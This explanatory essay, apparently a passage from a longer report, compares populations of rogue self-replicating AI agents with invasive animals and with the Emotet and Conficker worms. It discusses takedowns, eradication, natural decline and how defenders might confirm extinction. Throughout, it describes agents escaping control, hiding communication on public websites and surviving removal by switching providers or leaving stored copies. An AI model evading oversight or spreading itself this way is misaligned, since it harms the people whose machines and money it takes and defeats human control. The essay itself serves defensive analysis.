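A goat can find its own food, but many agents depend on services that a few companies control. *Personality Self-Replicators* names hosting companies, model providers and payment systems as places to intervene, along with security flaws in the agents' own software. Software makers can also fix the flaws that agents use to enter new hosts, and chip makers can limit who buys new hardware.

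| Who acts | Effect on agents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stops every agent it can identify among its customers | Agents that run an open-weight model themselves |
| Hosting company | Shuts down the servers it rents to them | Machines that belong to somebody else |
| Payment company | Stops them from paying their bills | Agents that use other forms of money or pay nothing |
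| Software maker | Closes a way into new hosts | Machines whose owners don't install the repair |
| Chip makers and sellers | Slow the growth in available hardware | Chips that people already own |

Cutting off a model can be very quick. According to *The Next Ecology*, an online essay, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models from 12 to 30 June 2026 on national security grounds. If that account is right, a single decision can stop every agent that relies on one company's model, but it also stops the work of all the company's ordinary customers. Agents that can switch to another provider would stop only until they switched.

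Repairing a software flaw is more like vaccinating animals than trapping them, because it protects hosts instead of removing invaders. Vaccination was central to the worldwide eradication of rinderpest, a deadly virus of cattle and their relatives, which PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) calls probably the most remarkable success of its kind. Vets had to reach the cattle herd by herd, but a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day.

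A software patch works only if owners install it. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed the patch. Patching also does nothing about agents that are already inside a system.

Open-weight models weaken several of these measures at once, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The most capable ones still need expensive machines, most of which are in data centres whose owners can inspect them. This limit protects defenders less each year, as smaller models gain abilities that only large ones had.

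### How Emotet came back

Emotet shows how much a central cut-off can achieve and how long the effect may last. Investigators discovered it in 2014, when it was a program for stealing banking details. It grew into a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, and its operators sold access to other criminals.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the Emotet botnet, which used several hundred servers around the world. They redirected the victims' computers to servers under police control, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Because the infected machines received their commands from Emotet's servers, the police could disconnect them from the criminals without visiting each one. That April, the police used the same connection to remove Emotet from the machines.

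*Personality Self-Replicators* points out that Emotet was spreading again within a year of the takedown. In November 2021, researchers saw TrickBot, a criminal network that had been one of Emotet's customers, installing new copies of Emotet on computers TrickBot had already infected. The police had cleared Emotet from its hosts, but by Bomford and O'Brien's conditions the takedown failed because it didn't stop immigration. Other criminals still had the program and a way to distribute it.

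The operation still gave potential victims about ten months of relief. A takedown of rogue agents could bring similar relief, but it would last only if defenders also dealt with whoever released the agents and fixed the flaws that let them in. Otherwise someone could restart the same agent from a stored copy.

### Can anyone remove every copy?

Some researchers doubt that drastic measures would work. An article in Vox suggests that killing a widely copied rogue AI might require shutting down all or much of the internet. Michael Vermeer, who studies such scenarios at RAND, complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". A shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and the defenders' own communications. Agents with their own models could keep running on machines that still had power, and copies stored on disk would survive.

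Pessimists can also argue that a population can recover from a few survivors. Bomford and O'Brien quote the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, who warned that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure" if the aim is eradication. Goats that increase by 75 per cent a year would recover from such an operation in about eight years, while agents that double every week would recover in less than seven weeks. Many powerful processors are already privately owned, with no central register of their owners, and police have found it very hard to eliminate networks of human hackers completely.

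The case for optimism is that working agents leave traces, which become more numerous as the agents multiply. Defenders also have far more computing power and can use AI to search for the agents. An agent that stays nearly inactive to avoid notice does little harm.

Both sides may be right about different agents. Complete removal looks feasible for agents that all depend on one provider, or that haven't left a network whose owner can shut it down. It looks unlikely for capable agents that run open-weight models on machines in many countries, though defenders might keep their numbers low. There is no public record of an attempt to eradicate an established population of such agents, so the second judgement is extrapolated from experience with botnets and animals.

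Continuing control would then be the realistic aim, and it doesn't require defenders to find every copy at once. If the number of agents doubles every week and a weekly sweep deletes 60 per cent of them, the population shrinks by a fifth each week. On average, 10,000 agents would fall to fewer than one in about 42 weeks. But if 100 of them ran on machines the sweep never reached, and could still find new hosts there, they would multiply to 10,000 in less than seven weeks.

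## Do rogue AI populations decline without intervention?

Some introduced animals multiply rapidly and then almost disappear without anyone trying to remove them, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. Well-documented cases are rare, and some of their causes have no counterpart in software, so people may not be able to just limit the damage from rogue AI agents until their numbers fall. The closest long-term record in computing is for the Conficker worm, which was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade after its makers abandoned it.

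A decline without intervention is one that happens when nobody is trying to remove the agents. Some agents will still stop because companies retire old models and people buy new computers for other reasons.

### How often do introduced animals collapse?

In *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) reviewed reports of population crashes in invasive species and concluded that large populations of invaders "occasionally collapse dramatically". The giant African snail and Canadian pondweed seemed to collapse regularly. Disease may explain the snail's collapses, but the cause of the pondweed's is unknown. Several other well-known collapses may have been low points in a repeating cycle. In some cases, a competitor that people introduced later had probably displaced the earlier invader.

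*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, by Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, quotes the two ecologists' conclusion that spontaneous crashes are "a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". Others disagree, and one study of non-native birds found many collapses, which it defined as falls of at least 90 per cent within ten years of the peak. Strayer and colleagues suspect that some reported crashes are not real. Ecologists usually compare the highest count with a later low one, but in a population that merely fluctuates, the highest count is partly luck and lower counts are bound to follow. When the team simulated populations that had no real bust, this method often found one.

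Simberloff and Gibbons checked whether invasive species decline on their own because some people argue that managers should leave them alone for that reason. The two ecologists reject this argument except for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly, and warn that even a species that eventually crashes may do lasting damage first.

### Which causes have a counterpart?

Invaders can use up a resource that built up slowly. Some foreign earthworms in North American forests may boom while they eat the accumulated leaf litter and decline once it is gone, as the reindeer of St Matthew Island did after stripping the lichen. Rogue agents could similarly use up stolen money, or run out of machines with a particular flaw as owners repair them.

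Predators and diseases may also start to attack an invader that arrived without its usual enemies, but this doesn't always reduce its numbers. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent over 20 years, partly because blue crabs ate more of them. Their numbers stayed about the same because enough young survived to replace the dead. Agents could also replace their losses if they copied themselves faster than their accounts expired.

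A later invader can push out an earlier one. Quagga mussels spread more slowly than zebra mussels but usually win where the two meet. In the Great Lakes, their takeover left far more mussels in total, and they did more harm. An old rogue agent might likewise lose its customers to agents with newer models. Suppose the price of an agent's work fell 13-fold a year, in line with Roodman and Bye's estimate, while its running costs stayed the same. An agent that earned $200 a day and cost $100 would be losing money after about 14 weeks, but it could avoid this by switching to a newer model. If the newer agents were also rogue, the decline of the old ones would not be reassuring.

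| Cause of decline in animals | Counterpart for AI agents | What could save the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Food runs out | Money runs out, or owners repair the flaw that lets agents in | New income or a different flaw |
| Enemies catch up | Routine security updates begin to recognise the agent | Changes to its files |
| A better competitor arrives | Newer models do the work more cheaply | Switching models |
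| The habitat changes | An account expires, or a company retires the model the agent uses | Another account or provider |
| Inbreeding | None | Not needed |
| Old age | None for the files, but hosts fail and owners replace them | A copy on another host |

The counterparts in the table mostly affect agents that rent machines or buy answers from a model provider. They can also take effect abruptly. When a company turns off a model, every agent that relies on it stops that day, whereas a hungry herd shrinks over a season or two.

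Because agents don't age, those that stop copying themselves can last as long as their hosts run and somebody pays for the electricity.

A population of rogue agents might also die out through incompetence, a kind of failure that has little to do with animals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, agents lost track of their progress on long tasks, often couldn't cope with unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. By July, however, OpenAI's agents could keep a joint project going for days, so this cause of decline is probably weakening.

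Companies can also set limits before they launch an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that copy themselves and keep running after their task ends, and suggests capping their number and total spending. A cap of $1,000 would stop an agent that costs $100 a day after ten days, even if everyone had forgotten about it. It would not stop an agent that had found its own income or moved to stolen machines.

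### The long decline of Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had just released a patch, but in January a third of machines still lacked it. A later version also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses for instructions, and the worm's makers could take control of the machines by registering just one of those addresses.

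The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. Many then led to "sinkholes", which DomainTools describes as servers that record which machines connect but give them no orders. This cut the worm off from its makers, except for two slips in March 2009 that let them regain some of the machines. It did not remove the worm from any computer, and Conficker kept copying itself.

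*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to track the Conficker worm in 62 countries. Infections grew along a logistic curve and peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because few vulnerable machines were left. They then fell by a nearly constant percentage each year. The median country's decline was 37 per cent a year, which halves infections about every 18 months, and rates across countries ranged from 23 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

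No single event started Conficker's decline. Microsoft had released all the repairs by early 2009, and the police made arrests in mid-2011, when the numbers were already falling. Infected machines dropped out one at a time as software cleaned them or their owners threw them away. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so owners of infected computers were less likely than other people to upgrade. Some countries had set up national centres to warn owners through their internet providers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after a clean-up.

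The record also includes counts from eWeek, Microsoft, DomainTools, the security writer Cluley (*Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*) and Bekker (2019, *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*).

| Date | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | More than 7 million | Internet addresses | eWeek |
| About 2011 | 3.2 million | Computers | Microsoft |
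| September 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Computers | Asghari and colleagues |
| About 2015 | More than 700,000 | Internet addresses | DomainTools |
| About the end of 2015 | More than 600,000 | Internet addresses | Cluley |
| July 2019 | Up to 500,000 | Computers | Bekker |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because a home computer's internet address may change every day. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses, although the worm was on fewer than a million machines.

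If Conficker had kept declining by 37 per cent a year after September 2014, about 110,000 infected computers would have remained in July 2019. Bekker's figure is more than four times as high. The difference may come from the methods used, but the decline may also have slowed because nobody maintained the machines that were still infected. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm whose internet phones kept failing because old Windows XP computers on the same network had the worm.

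Antivirus programs and Microsoft's automatic removal tool were deleting Conficker throughout its decline, so without them it would presumably have lasted even longer.

A population of AI agents could decline faster or more slowly than Conficker did. Conficker needed no money and used so little processor time that most owners never noticed it. An agent that runs a model on its host uses far more processor time, and an owner whose computer becomes unusably slow is likely to do something about it. But Conficker could run only on certain versions of Windows, so it had fewer computers to infect as people replaced their old ones. Zhou and Freeman expect a self-replicating model to work out unfamiliar devices for itself. If it can, replacing an old machine would delete one copy, but the new machine might be just as suitable a host.

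### Does the history of worms show that feral AI would be manageable?

In a reply to a reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls worms and viruses "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and civilisation has not collapsed. Boudry thinks some feral AI might steal processor time unnoticed, but an entire industry would be trying to find it. Boudry expects a permanent arms race that neither side wins, and notes in the essay that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

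However, worms can't plan or repair themselves, and they use only the methods their makers gave them. While Conficker's makers could reach it, they released new versions that spread in more ways and were harder to cut off. After they lost contact, it stopped improving. Air and colleagues expect an AI worm to find flaws in systems it hasn't encountered before, change how it hides and persist while defenders respond. The natural experiment included no programs that could do this.

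Boudry could answer that worms caused no catastrophe even with human authors to plan for them and repair them. This is a fair point, but a criminal group has only a few people, who take days or weeks to write a new version. If every copy of an agent could do the same work, there might be thousands of authors. Boudry expects defenders to use AI too, with obedient systems hunting the feral ones. The history of worms can't show which side would gain more, because for most of that history neither side had such help.

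The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it largely manageable. Sourbut also notes that AI agents have broken into systems and out of test environments, but that a full escape remains hypothetical. There is therefore no population of escaped agents whose rise or decline could be compared with Conficker's.

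Even if Boudry is right that feral AI would do limited harm, an arms race would not mean that its population was declining. Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. Individual worms have faded over the decades, but malicious software as a whole has not, because people keep writing more of it.

### How a shrinking population can last

If the cats on a city's streets die faster than they breed, they will disappear unless owners keep abandoning pets. The ecologist H. Ronald Pulliam analysed this situation in *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation* (1988). The streets are a "sink", a place where deaths exceed births, so the population lasts only while newcomers arrive. A "source" is a place where births exceed deaths and the surplus moves away.

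For a sink with a steady stream of arrivals,

number next week = (share carried over × number this week) + arrivals.

The share carried over allows for both losses and new births or copies. Suppose defenders delete 40 per cent of a group of rogue agents each week, while the agents' own copying adds 20 per cent. The share carried over is then 80 per cent. If people also release ten new agents a week, the number settles where the weekly loss equals the arrivals:

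steady number = arrivals ÷ (1 − share carried over) = 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50.

A group of 50 agents has a net loss of ten members, which ten new releases replace. Smaller groups grow towards 50 and larger ones shrink towards it. Someone who counted about 50 agents every week for a year might conclude that the population was sustaining itself, but it would be gone within months if the releases stopped.

| Share carried over each week | Steady number with ten arrivals a week | Time to fall below one agent, on average, if arrivals stop |
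|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 50 | 18 weeks |
| 95% | 200 | 2 years |
| 99% | 1,000 | 13 years |

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a lineage of agents can persist once it starts copies faster than they are taken down. A population can last even if no lineage meets that condition, as long as new agents keep joining it.

People could release new agents deliberately, and Air and colleagues warn that even groups with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating ones. New agents could also come from repeated accidents, if companies keep testing agents in environments that don't contain them. In the example with 50 agents, halving the releases to five a week would halve the steady number to 25. Defenders could get the same result by deleting 60 per cent of the agents each week instead of 40, which would reduce the share carried over from 80 to 60 per cent. Finding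 whoever releases the agents may be easier than deleting that many.

Defenders would first need to know that the population was a sink, meaning that it would die out without new releases. They might be able to tell from the agents' files, but not from a count of the agents. If most of the agents they caught had been running for only a few days and carried an original set of files, somebody was probably still releasing them. Notes inherited from several earlier copies would suggest that the agents were reproducing.

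### What would show that the agents are extinct?

Inactivity is weak evidence of decline. The Code Red worm stopped spreading in July 2001 because its program followed a timetable. Scientific American's *Code Red* carried a warning from Carnegie Mellon University's emergency response team that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August, and it did. Animals can also stay scarce for years and then surge, as spiny water fleas did in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, when a change in conditions set off an outbreak.

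Early counts can also miss activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that, after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, researchers found the agents had reached at least 12 more websites. Defenders who had checked only the wiki would have seen the activity stop there and might have wrongly concluded that it had stopped everywhere.

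Thorough searching also can't solve the problem of stored copies. An agent's files can remain in a backup, in a criminal's collection or on a researcher's disk after its last running copy stops, and keeping them costs almost nothing.

Smallpox is a useful comparison because it is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the virus still exists in laboratory freezers. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, caught smallpox, probably from a laboratory in the building where she worked, and died. Health officials still declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after at least two years of searching the places where it had last spread. They meant that the virus no longer passed from person to person, even if stored samples remained.

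A similar standard for rogue agents would require that releases had stopped and that searches found no running copies, using methods that had reliably found test agents under the same conditions. The searches would also have to last long enough to catch a restart. Suppose a single stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of being launched in any week. Ten quiet weeks would be very weak evidence that it was gone, because a surviving copy would have a 90 per cent chance of staying dormant that long. The chance of a restart would reach 95 per cent only after 299 weeks, almost six years. With 100 such copies, it would take three weeks. A person could also keep a copy until the defenders stopped searching, and no fixed waiting period would rule that out.

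Defenders could learn more by testing whether a stored copy would still work, as botanists test old seeds by trying to make them sprout. An investigator could start a captured agent on a closed network that imitated current conditions, including repaired flaws, cancelled accounts and retired models. If it repeatedly failed to find a host or pay for one, other stored copies of that version would probably fail too. Investigators would also have to test the old files with any newer model that somebody might plug into them, and repeat the test as better models appeared.

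A model provider could also use the sinkhole method by recording requests from a closed account for several years, rather than only rejecting them. If only the rogue agents had used that account, a request would show that a copy had restarted or never stopped. The record would miss agents that had switched to another provider or ran their own model, just as Conficker's sinkholes missed infected machines behind firewalls that blocked their calls.
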